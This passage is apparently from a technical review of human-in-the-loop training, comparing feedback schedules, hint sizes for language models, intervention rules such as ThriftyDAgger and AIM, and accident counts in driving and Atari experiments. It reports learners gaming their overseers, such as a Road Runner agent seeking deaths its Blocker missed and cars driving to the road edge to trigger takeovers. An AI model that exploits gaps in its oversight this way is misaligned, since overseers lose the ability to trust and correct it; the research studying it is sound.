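Harnack and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters for learning without feedback and reused them at every other frequency. Their results show what an engineer would gain by adding feedback to an existing system, but may understate what a learner tuned for frequent feedback could do. The tuning also covered only the first 10 or 20 passes through the training targets. On three of the arms, agents with little feedback later got worse, while those with frequent feedback did not. The short tuning period may explain this, or the networks may have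 lost some of their ability to correct their predictions, a problem known as *capacity loss*. Comparing each group's best result leaves out this decline, so it overstates how well agents with little feedback would do unless someone tests them throughout training and stops at the right time.

The scripted teacher makes mistakes, because an arm sometimes has to move away from a target to reach it. This is why the probability stops at 0.99. If a detour needs one move away from the target, the arm has to propose that move about 10 times on average at a probability of 0.9, and about 100 times at 0.99. Some of the harm at the highest frequencies may therefore come from this teacher's simple rule, and a person who recognised a useful detour might do less harm while checking just as often.

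### A schedule that rises

Because the best frequency changed during training, Harnack and colleagues tried a schedule on the 2-joint KUKA. They started with no feedback, then raised its probability to 0.5 at the 14th pass through the training targets and to 0.99 at the 18th. Performance dropped briefly after the switch, but averaged over all of training, these agents did better than agents with a fixed probability because they learned quickly alone at first and then improved steadily with frequent feedback.

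Most proposals for human overseers instead reduce intervention over time. DAgger gradually lowers the expert's share of control, and Stahlhut and colleagues expected feedback to matter most early on, when the learner knows least, although they didn't test this. The rising schedule is only a proof of concept. Harnack and colleagues chose it by hand after seeing how fixed frequencies performed on the same arm, and they tested it only on that arm. They suggest frequent feedback late in training as a rule of thumb, but it would have been the wrong choice for the 4-joint NAO. Even on the 2-joint KUKA, the best result with a fixed probability of 0.3 was slightly better than the best with 0.99.

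A rising schedule would also take a lot of a human teacher's time. If 2% of a skilled arm's moves are mistakes, a teacher who checks 99% of its moves would undo only about 2% of them.

Harnack and colleagues propose a way to choose the frequency for the start of training without first training agents at all eleven frequencies. An engineer runs an untrained agent with the teacher but without any learning, then divides its failure rate by the rate without the teacher. The result measures how much of the task's difficulty remains. In their experiments, the best frequencies for early training left about 78% to 95% of the difficulty.

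Suppose an untrained arm misses 90% of targets alone, 81% with a feedback probability of 0.4, and 45% with a probability of 0.9. The remaining difficulty is 90% (81/90) at 0.4 and 50% (45/90) at 0.9, so the heuristic favours 0.4. At 0.9 the teacher makes the task so easy that the arm may not learn to do it alone. This explanation fits the results, but Harnack and colleagues derived the range from the same five arms, using a different baseline failure rate for some of them. They haven't tested whether the range predicts the best frequency on a new task.

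### Early, sporadic and late advice

*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compared three schedules for advice from human teachers. Ten volunteers advised a learner in a version of Pac-Man with a five-by-five grid, two pieces of food and one ghost. They gave advice on about 1% of steps, either mostly early in training, evenly throughout, or mostly late. Giving most of the advice early was far more efficient than either of the other schedules.

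This seems to contradict the rising schedule, but the two experiments used different kinds of help. Undoing a move only rules out one option, whereas the volunteers indicated which action was best. A learner that knows nothing can use that information immediately. The Pac-Man settings also favoured early advice, because the weight on human input fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 30,000 attempts, so the same advice counted only a tenth as much at attempt 27,000 as at the beginning. This setting probably explains some of the advantage of early advice, but the experiment can't show how much.

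Yu and colleagues also used simulated advisers to vary accuracy along with frequency. On Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, advice on 1% of steps sped up learning when it was right 80% of the time. When advice came on every step but was right only half the time, which is chance level with two possible moves, learning was far worse than with no advice. In that condition, one of the four methods they tested for using advice failed to learn the task at all. Cruz and colleagues likewise found that inconsistent feedback could delay learning considerably. More frequent advice increases both the benefit of a good adviser and the damage from an unreliable one.

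Scripted advisers can also judge actions too narrowly. In Pac-Man, the learner did better with the volunteers than with a program that based its feedback on one winning strategy. The program marked every other action as wrong, even those that could also have led to a win. People sometimes approved a move toward the ghost because it would reach the food sooner. Simulations with scripted teachers may therefore underestimate how much feedback a learner can use when its teacher accepts several good solutions.

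### Doubling the number of takeovers

*Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2025) varied how often a human took over in a driving simulator. The learner, iDDQN, steered a car at 32 to 40 km/h, and a person took the wheel at regular intervals. In the standard setting, the person took over every 20,000 steps, up to five times.

Doubling the frequency of takeovers improved performance early in training, but the gain was not proportional to the extra human effort. The learner with more frequent takeovers also had double the limit on takeovers and received more of them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of the total amount of help. A cleaner test would give both learners the same number of human-controlled steps and change only the spacing.

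A second comparison varied the weight given to the human's actions when the learner updated its value estimates. The weight either stayed at 0, 0.5 or 1, or fell gradually from 1 to 0 over 80,000 steps.

| Weight on human actions | Average reward, training environment | Average reward, new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 1 to 0 | 859 | 235 |
| Always 1 | 812 | 157 |
| Always 0.5 | 695 | 82 |
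| Always 0 | 762 | 78 |

The falling weight did best, especially on roads the learner had not seen in training. This supports reducing a human's influence over time but not making takeovers rarer, because the takeovers stayed equally spaced. With five takeovers 20,000 steps apart, the last one or two carried no weight.

Sygkounas and colleagues attribute the poor result at 0.5 to conflicts between the human's actions and the learner's. But their published formula sets the human's term to zero whenever nobody intervenes, so a weight of 0.5 halves the value estimate on all those steps, which may have caused part of the problem. They also did only two training runs, with different random seeds, for each setting that involved a human. The gap of 47 points between the top two settings in the training environment is small compared with standard deviations of 130 and 165, so only the difference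 on new roads looks substantial.

### How much of the answer to give a language model

Recent experiments with language models vary the size of a hint. The model tries to solve a problem, usually in mathematics, after seeing the first part of a worked solution. If the solution has ten steps and the *hint ratio* is 0.2, the model sees the first two steps and must produce the other eight. This resembles a takeover at the start of an attempt, but it doesn't have to take any human time. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a language model writes the hints from the problem and its reference solution.

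Hints help because of how these models learn. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

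where p is the success rate. With eight attempts, this chance is about 8% when p is 1%, 99% when p is 50%, and 34% when p is 95%. A hint that raises the success rate from 1% to 50% thus makes almost every group useful for training, while one that raises it to 95% wastes two groups in three.

Training with hints can improve a model's performance on problems without hints. In *QuestA* (2025), a small model initially averaged 53.1% on hard mathematics benchmarks. Further training raised its average to 60.4% when the training used no hints and to 63.3% when it used partial solutions as hints. None of the tests included hints.

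Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) test the hint dose most directly, in *ADHint*. Their system first has the model attempt a problem alone, then sets the hint ratio to a chosen maximum multiplied by the share of attempts that failed, plus a little random noise. With a maximum of 0.2, a problem that the model fails 75% of the time gets a hint of about 15% of the solution. For models that handle both images and text, a maximum of 0.2 gave better results than higher or lower values. At that setting, attempts with hints earned an average reward of 0.5 to 0.7, close to the range where groups are most often mixed. The 0.2 maximum isn't a general rule, because the researchers used 0.4 for a text-only model.

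Too much hinting caused the same kind of failure that the 7-joint KUKA showed early in training. Zhang and colleagues found that some methods with high hint ratios earned training rewards above 0.9 but left the model worse at solving problems alone. With one 7-billion-parameter model, two such methods averaged 43.7% and 51.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for training without hints and 58.6% for ADHint. These methods differ in more than the hint ratio, so the ratio may account for only part of the gap. In another test, they pooled attempts with and without hints when calculating the group average. Reward kept rising on attempts with hints and collapsed on attempts without them.

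The content of a hint matters as well as its length. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* contrasts a hint that suggests factoring an expression with one that supplies the factors. Both may raise the success rate during training, but the second does the critical step for the model, so the model may not learn to do it itself.

These systems make the task much easier than Harnack and colleagues' heuristic allows. If a model fails 90% of the time alone and 40% with a hint, the hint leaves only 44% of the difficulty, well below the heuristic's range of 78% to 95%. One likely reason this can still work is that ADHint also trains on attempts without hints, so the model keeps practising the task it will be tested on. The simulated arms with frequent feedback had no such practice until they had to work without feedback.

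Adjusting the amount of help to the learner seems to work better than fixing it in advance. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared four fixed hint lengths with random and adaptive ones on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average mathematics score was 24.0 with the shortest fixed length, 31.5 to 31.7 with the other three, 32.1 with random lengths and 34.2 with the full adaptive method. On general benchmarks, random lengths did worse than every fixed length and the adaptive method again did best, so varying the length doesn't by itself explain the adaptive method's gain. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their difficulty-based rule with one that simply reduced hints over time, average scores fell by 1 to 2 points.

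*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler adaptive rule. The model first attempts every problem without a hint. After each pass through the problems, the hint for a problem grows by one segment of the solution if the model failed every attempt, and shrinks by one segment if it succeeded at least once. If the model fails a problem in the first two passes and solves it in the third, the hint goes from nothing to one segment, then two, then back to one. Each problem therefore has its own schedule, and nobody has to choose the switching points by hand as Harnack and colleagues did.

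A rule like this gives less help than is best according to the formula for mixed groups. With eight attempts per problem, the hint is as likely to grow as to shrink when the success rate is about 8%, because the chance of at least one success is then about half. Many groups would contain no successes, so training would waste more attempts than it would at a success rate of 50%. But the model would do more of each solution itself, and would have less to relearn once the hints were gone.

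## Tests of rules for deciding when a human steps in

Systems that train language models with hints can adjust the help after an attempt fails, but a car or a robot arm needs a rule that works during the attempt, before the failure. Researchers have proposed several such rules, most of them as changes to DAgger, a method in which an expert labels every state the learner visits.

### Leaving the decision to the human

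Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the expert choose when to take over. Training starts from a cloned policy and repeats these steps:

1. The policy drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe.
2. The expert takes over, steers back to safety and returns control.
3. The expert's actions during these recoveries join the training data, and the system discards the policy's own steps.
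4. The policy trains on all the data collected so far.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and cloning on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. Each method started with 10,000 recorded actions from a human driver and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy controlled the car more of the time. They suspect that the driver's labels got worse because the car no longer responded reliably to the steering wheel.

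The researchers also trained a real car to avoid simulated obstacles. In 5,000 test steps, the HG-DAgger policy never hit an obstacle or left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers consider this too little data to establish a difference. HG-DAgger also requires an expert who watches constantly and reacts quickly.

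### Predicting disagreement

Zhang and Cho's *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) had already proposed a way to avoid constant watching. Their algorithm, SafeDAgger, adds a second network that uses the camera image to predict whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. If so, the expert drives, and only those states get labels. Both networks are then retrained. The expert's share of control fell from round to round even though the threshold stayed fixed. In a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert, SafeDAgger needed far fewer queries than DAgger and drove more laps without a crash.

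SafeDAgger uses the same prediction to request help and to end it, so a prediction that hovers around the threshold passes control back and forth. *LazyDAgger* includes this cost in its measure of the supervisor's burden,

B = L·C + D,

where C is the number of switches in either direction, D is the number of steps the human controls, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in steps. Suppose L is 5. Ten takeovers of two steps each cost 5 × 20 + 20 = 120, while two takeovers of ten steps cost 5 × 4 + 20 = 40, although the human performs 20 actions either way.

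LazyDAgger requests help as SafeDAgger does but changes how takeovers end. While the human acts, the system measures the difference between the human's action and the policy's instead of predicting it, and returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.1, and the difference over five steps is 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.05. Even with perfect predictions, SafeDAgger would switch four times and LazyDAgger twice. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the human's actions so that each takeover covers more of the states around the problem.

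On three simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained neural network as the expert, LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger. It performed about as well as DAgger with 88% fewer expert actions. On a real robot that manipulated fabric, LazyDAgger again made 60% fewer switches, and its success rate was 60% higher than SafeDAgger's. In a simulated fabric task, however, LazyDAgger needed more supervisor actions than SafeDAgger, so whether it saves time there depends on how long a switch takes.

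### Novelty, risk and a budget

Disagreement with the expert is an imperfect sign of danger. A robot gripper can take a very different path through empty space without any harm, while a tiny difference can ruin a grasp. *ThriftyDAgger* therefore uses two other tests, and the robot asks for help if either exceeds its threshold:

- *Novelty* is the disagreement among several policies, each trained on a different resample of the expert data. When their proposed actions vary widely, the robot is probably in an unfamiliar state.
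- *Risk* is one minus a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task from its current state, with later success counting for less. It can be high in a familiar state, for example when a ring has wedged against the peg it should slide over.

The human keeps control until both the robot's action is close to the human's and the risk has fallen below a lower threshold, the median risk for states the robot has visited.

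The user chooses a target rate of requests, and the algorithm uses it to set the thresholds for novelty and risk. For a target of 1% of steps, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the values for states the robot has already visited, so 1% of those states exceed it. Since either test can trigger a request, the combined rate can approach 2%. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

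In that experiment a person used a keyboard to help a simulated arm thread a ring over a peg. Every interactive method started with 30 demonstrations and had 10,000 steps of further training. The counts of takeovers and human steps below are averages over successful training attempts.

| Rule | Takeovers per attempt | Human steps per attempt | Intervention rate | Unaided success rate (100 attempts) |
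|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | – | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 18% | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 11% | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 17% | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 42% | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty test only | 0.99 | 7.8 | 7% | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk test only | 0.79 | 35.1 | 33% | 49% |

ThriftyDAgger triggered takeovers less often than the earlier rules, but its takeovers lasted about 50 steps, compared with 5 for SafeDAgger. The 1% budget limited how often takeovers began, but the human still controlled 42% of the steps. If we include switching time, ThriftyDAgger is less work for the human than LazyDAgger only when taking control and handing it back together take longer than about 52 steps.

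ThriftyDAgger's policy also learned from more human actions, which may explain part of its lead. The extra actions can't explain all of it, because the version with only the risk test received nearly as many and did no better than LazyDAgger.

In a second test, a real surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs. The cloned policy failed all 15 attempts. The policy trained with HG-DAgger succeeded in 10 and the one trained with ThriftyDAgger in 12, but that difference is too small to rank the two methods.

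### Three robots and a card game

Robot-gated control should help most when one person supervises several robots. In ThriftyDAgger's user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the peg task for 350 steps per method. Between requests for help, they played a card-matching memory game. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead.

| Rule | Takeovers | Human steps | Rings threaded | Card pairs found |
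|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The paper's headline gains in human and robot performance come from this table. With ThriftyDAgger, people found 58% more card pairs and the robots threaded 80% more rings than with LazyDAgger. Both figures measure performance with a person on call, not how well the robots had learned to work alone. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two rules.

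Participants using HG-DAgger had no card game to distract them but still completed only 5.1 insertions. Watching three robots at once apparently made it hard to notice which one needed help. Continuous watching might work much better with one robot.

### Learning when a human would step in

ThriftyDAgger holds requests near a chosen rate, even after the policy has improved. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, instead train a network to predict whether the expert would step in. Their method, AIM, works as follows:

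1. The expert watches the first one or two attempts and takes over when necessary.
2. In each state where the expert has acted, the network learns a score of −1 for the expert's action. It learns +1 for the policy's current action if that differs from the expert's by more than a tolerance.
3. An update like Q-learning's passes scores back from later states to earlier ones, so that the score can rise before a mistake happens.
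4. The robot asks for help when the score of its proposed action is above the 95th percentile for states in which it has acted before.
5. The expert keeps control until the two actions are close again.

As the policy learns to match the expert, fewer of its actions get a target of +1, and scores fall. By contrast, the actions chosen by several policies can continue to differ in a state the robot now handles well.

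Cai and colleagues compared AIM with ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, which brings in the expert when its policies disagree by more than a fixed threshold. The tasks were driving through heavy traffic and navigating four rooms on a grid. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of the expert's time. For HG-DAgger, this included the time the expert spent watching, so its policy had only 2,000 steps of experience in total.

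| Rule | Driving: intervention rate | Driving: unaided success | Four rooms: intervention rate | Four rooms: unaided success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 45% | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 55% | 60% | 36% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 21% | 58% | 27% | 42% |
| AIM | 24% | 82% | 9% | 63% |

In driving, AIM came close to the expert's own success rate of 84%. Its overall intervention rate there was slightly higher than ThriftyDAgger's, so its advantage came from the policy learning more from a similar amount of help. In the four rooms, AIM also needed much less help, about 400 expert steps compared with 2,000. When AIM did not pass scores back to earlier states, its success rate in driving fell to 57%, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's.

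AIM requested help less often as the policy learned to handle each difficult spot, while ThriftyDAgger kept requesting it in the same places. The percentile threshold doesn't guarantee this decline, because 5% of past states score above it however good the policy is. The request rate falls below 5% only if new states score lower than old ones.

All the experts in these experiments were neural networks. In the first two attempts, they stepped in whenever their action differed from the policy's by more than a certain amount, which is the kind of difference AIM's network learns to predict. A person who tolerates a harmless difference, or takes over because of a vague worry, would be harder to predict. The results therefore show that AIM can learn a simple, consistent rule, but they don't show that it can predict when a person would step in.

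### When the learner is confidently wrong

A robot-gated rule fails if the robot makes a mistake without detecting it. Disagreement among policies is a weak safeguard because the policies learn from largely the same data. If five policies all propose driving straight, their disagreement is zero, even when the expert would brake.

In a driving simulator example from Cai and colleagues, a car in front suddenly turned right and the expert judged a takeover necessary, but the uncertainty estimate did not predict the danger. At a later bend, the estimate triggered a request for help although the policy was driving correctly. The researchers also found that, in states that called for a sharp turn or hard braking, policies trained with the uncertainty-based rules departed from the expert's action more often throughout training than AIM's policy did.

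The peg experiment also tested the trained policies with a person available to help. When the person decided when to step in, all 20 attempts succeeded. LazyDAgger failed nine of its 20 attempts, and the version of ThriftyDAgger with only the risk test failed eight. In its successful attempts, that version asked for help only 0.33 times on average. The failures could come from requests that the robot never made or from takeovers that ended too early, and the published counts don't separate the two. The full ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts, though that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

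A rule's safety also depends on its threshold. Kelly and colleagues recorded how much an ensemble of policies disagreed each time a driver took over, and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in states above the threshold as when it started in states below it. But raising the threshold by a fairly small factor made the system classify dangerous parts of the road as safe, so a designer who raises it slightly to save human time could lose much of the protection.

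AIM probably has a similar blind spot. Its +1 targets come only from states where the expert has acted, so near a new kind of hazard it depends on the network to generalize correctly. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had the same problem. Occasional checks at random times, like those in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm, would catch some of these errors, but none of the four robot-gated rules, from SafeDAgger to AIM, includes them.

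### Treating silence as approval

Another way to reduce interventions is to learn more from each one. HG-DAgger copies the expert's recoveries but ignores what made them necessary. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a learner that can go left, which always leads to a takeover, or right, which never does. A policy that goes left every time and then copies the recovery perfectly has no training error under HG-DAgger, even though the expert has to keep stepping in.

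Their method, EIL, learns a cost for each action from three kinds of evidence. The policy's actions well before a takeover should cost less than a fixed limit, because the expert did not intervene. Its actions just before the takeover should cost more than the limit. During the takeover, the expert's action should cost less than any alternative. The designer has to choose when "just before" begins. For a one-tenth-scale model car, the researchers chose the last 15 steps before the takeover.

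One experiment varied how readily a simulated expert intervened. A very strict expert used many labels and kept the car out of situations it could have learned from. A very tolerant one gave too little feedback, and an intermediate standard worked best. In a separate racing game, the simulated expert gave inconsistent scores to situations that looked alike, and both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving early.

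With a human expert and the real model car, EIL needed more help than HG-DAgger to learn a right turn without collisions: 311 human-controlled steps compared with 223, and 1,120 steps in total compared with 560. But after 24 rounds, EIL's steering was 38% less jerky by the researchers' measure. HG-DAgger had learned mainly from abrupt recoveries, and it swerved even when nothing was wrong.

### Modelling the decision and penalizing the takeover

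A person may also not step in because it takes too much effort. MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, accounts for this with an effort term in its formula for the probability of an intervention. It trains two networks together, the policy and a model of what the person expects the robot to do, to predict when the person stepped in and what they did.

MILE matched or beat every alternative, including HG-DAgger, in four simulated tasks, with training data from only 15 attempts in three of the tasks and 5 in the other. The simulated humans decided when to intervene using MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage, so a test with a real person is more informative. In that test, a robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, starting from a policy that could not do it. MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each, while the other imitation methods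 improved little in six rounds. In a study with ten people, MILE's formula also predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier interventions.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the interventions as the reward for reinforcement learning. The learner gets a negative reward when the human steps in and zero otherwise. The human therefore doesn't have to be a near-optimal expert, and the policy can learn to outperform them.

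This reward avoids the rescue problem that misled the delivery robot. If a human takes over on 90% of its attempts at the steps and each takeover subtracts 1 point, the steps are worth −0.9 and the ramp, where nobody intervenes, is worth 0. But the robot also gets 0 for any mistake the human overlooks, so the method depends heavily on when people step in. It may also need more data than the imitation methods. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's simulations, it tied with MILE on one task but gave unreliable results overall, possibly because the data set was small.

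### Spreading one correction over several states

A policy that makes a mistake would often repeat it over the next few steps, but a takeover prevents the robot from reaching the states where that would happen. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) predict those states. Their method, PPL, forecasts where the car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps applying its current action. The person sees this path on the screen and decides whether to take over for those ten steps.

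Whenever the human acts, PPL records that the human's action was better than the robot's in the current state and in each of the next L predicted states. It then trains the policy to make the human's action more likely than the robot's in all of these states, and to copy the human's actions directly. With L = 4, each human action produces five comparisons, so a ten-step takeover produces 50.

The person never chose an action for the predicted states, however, and the right correction now may be wrong four steps later. The paper's bound on how far the policy falls short of the human is of order

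√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

Here ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref measures how wrong the borrowed corrections are, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the comparisons differ from those the policy visits. Raising L increases δ_pref but reduces δ_dist. In the driving tests, L = 4 worked best, and success declined at higher values.

With a simulated expert, PPL's success rate was 81%, compared with 42% when the policy only copied the expert's actions. In both versions the expert looked ahead before intervening, so most of the gain came from the comparisons.

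Cai and colleagues ran the driving experiment with a neural expert and with five students, which lets readers see how well simulated experts substitute for people. PVP in the table is an earlier human-gated method. Training lasted 10,000 steps, except for PPL with the neural expert, which took 6,000.

| Method | Neural expert: intervention rate | Neural expert: unaided success | Students: intervention rate | Students: unaided success |
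|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 29% | 49% | 32% | 45% |
| EIL | 39% | 11% | 69% | 1% |
| PVP | 25% | 56% | 49% | 46% |
| PPL | 20% | 80% | 29% | 76% |

PPL did best with both kinds of expert, and the students needed about 12 minutes to train it. EIL almost never succeeded, so treating a lack of intervention as approval worked much less well in traffic than on a single turn with a model car. With EIL and PVP, where the human decides when to step in, students intervened far more than the neural expert did. With ThriftyDAgger, the two intervened at nearly the same rate, probably because the robot makes that decision. Simulated experts may therefore estimate the workload reasonably well under robot-gated rules but badly underestimate it under human-gated ones.

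## Experiments that count accidents during learning

Most tests of takeover rules measure how much help a learner needed and how well it performed alone afterwards, but not how many accidents it had while learning. A smaller group of experiments counts those accidents.

### A human blocker, then an automatic one

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a reinforcement learner could master a task without a single catastrophe. In each of three Atari games, one outcome counted as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A player can avoid each of these by acting differently at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

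The procedure had three steps:

1. For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. The learner received a penalty for each blocked action.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting that it would block some safe actions so that it would miss as few catastrophic ones as possible.
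3. The Blocker replaced the human for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw it, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second, so the learner earned more by finding deaths that the Blocker missed. Deaths were mostly rare for 16 million frames. Then the learner found that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, which looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of a learner without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes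 in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. *UniIntervene++* instead trains its intervention agent alongside the policy so that both can change together.

When the researchers penalized catastrophic actions without blocking them, the rate of catastrophes fell but never reached zero. In Pong, a learner that had mastered the game still attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and the randomness in its choices. They concluded that the network was forgetting the penalties as catastrophes became rare in its recent experience. Accidents may therefore return if an overseer leaves once they have stopped.

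Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the human must judge to find one such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. But after 200,000 frames the learner had become so much better at avoiding the danger zone that ρ was about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a learner that started at that level would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, they estimate at least a year. A safer learner needs fewer interventions, but the human has to watch for much longer to collect each example.

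### Guardians in simulated traffic

Later researchers let the overseer take over and drive, mostly in MetaDrive, a simulator that counts every collision with a vehicle or obstacle. In Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, the overseer is a trained driving policy. This *guardian* takes over whenever it would itself have chosen the learner's action with a probability below a threshold η. The method, EGPO, comes with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, with later steps counting for less:

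ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)).

Here ε is the guardian's own chance of acting unsafely at each step, γ is the discount factor, and K measures how many actions the guardian permits. If γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and at most three actions pass the test at any step, the limit is 31,800ε. For a guardian that errs once in a million steps, that is about 0.03 unsafe steps. The proof assumes that no action has a probability above 1. Probability densities over continuous steering can exceed 1, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the simulated car.

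EGPO kept collisions during training close to zero. After about 200,000 steps, its policy reached the destination alone in 85% of test drives, compared with 68% for the best reinforcement learner that explored without a guardian and 72% for a learner trained only on recordings of the guardian's driving. Weaker guardians allowed more collisions. Raising η above 0.05 made the guardian stricter, so the learner explored less and its final policy was worse.

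Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replaced the guardian with a person at a steering wheel. Their method, HACO, trained for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes. The person controlled 8,316 of those steps, and the car had about 30 collisions. The reinforcement learner SAC, with no overseer, had about 2,768 collisions in a million steps. Driving alone after training, HACO's policy had a success rate of 83% and SAC's had 82%.

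HACO had about 92 times fewer collisions than SAC, but it trained for 33 times fewer steps. Its collision rate was 1.0 per 1,000 steps, compared with 2.8 for SAC, so most of the reduction came from finishing sooner. These rates probably understate how much the person protected the car, because SAC's average includes many steps after it had learned to drive. Comparing the first 30,000 steps of each would be fairer, though SAC would not have a useful policy by then. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots (2025)*, two learners without human help had learned almost nothing after 40,000 steps in the same simulator.

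In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for their method, PVP, with a person at a keyboard. PVP assigns a value of +1 to the human's action and −1 to the action it replaced, then passes these values back to earlier states. The table also includes Mandlekar and colleagues' IWR, which gives takeovers extra weight, and two reinforcement learners with no overseer, TD3 and PPO.

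| Method | Human share of training data | Training steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drives throughout | 100% | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 | – |
| HG-DAgger | 76% | 51,000 | 56 | 1.1 | 5% |
| IWR | 79% | 45,000 | 52 | 1.2 | 47% |
| HACO | 48% | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 | 14% |
| PVP | 37% | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |
| TD3 | 0% | 1 million | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% |
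| PPO | 0% | 1 million | 24,340 | 24.3 | 69% |

PVP had far fewer collisions in total than TD3 but slightly more per step. Even the human driver hit something about once every 770 steps, which limits how safe any human guardian could make the task. HACO did much worse here than in its original experiment. The keyboard or a different overseer may explain the drop, but so may chance, because each method had so few runs.

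Extra collisions after training can also outnumber those avoided during it. In unaided tests, PVP's policy had 0.90 collisions per drive and TD3's had 0.47. At those rates, PVP's extra collisions would equal the number it avoided during training after about 3,900 unaided drives. However, TD3 completed fewer routes, so its cars may have had less chance to hit anything.

More recent methods also try to reduce both accidents and human effort. The driving system in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles (2026)* penalizes violations and takeovers, and gives extra training weight to the moments around them. *ParkingWorld (2026)* describes H-DSAC, a successor to PVP that applies the same idea to real-world driving.

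### Safe during training but useless alone

A guardian can prevent accidents while the learner learns nothing useful. Without the part of EGPO that discourages takeovers, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road, where the guardian took control. Its success rate without the guardian was zero. HACO failed in the same way with a human overseer, so the delivery robot's rescue problem also occurs in practice.

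In HACO, a fixed penalty for each takeover caused the opposite failure, and the car stayed at its starting point. People often take over late, after the learner has begun to correct itself, so a fixed penalty can punish the correction. HACO instead bases the penalty on how much the learner's action and the human's differ in direction. The penalty is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are opposite.

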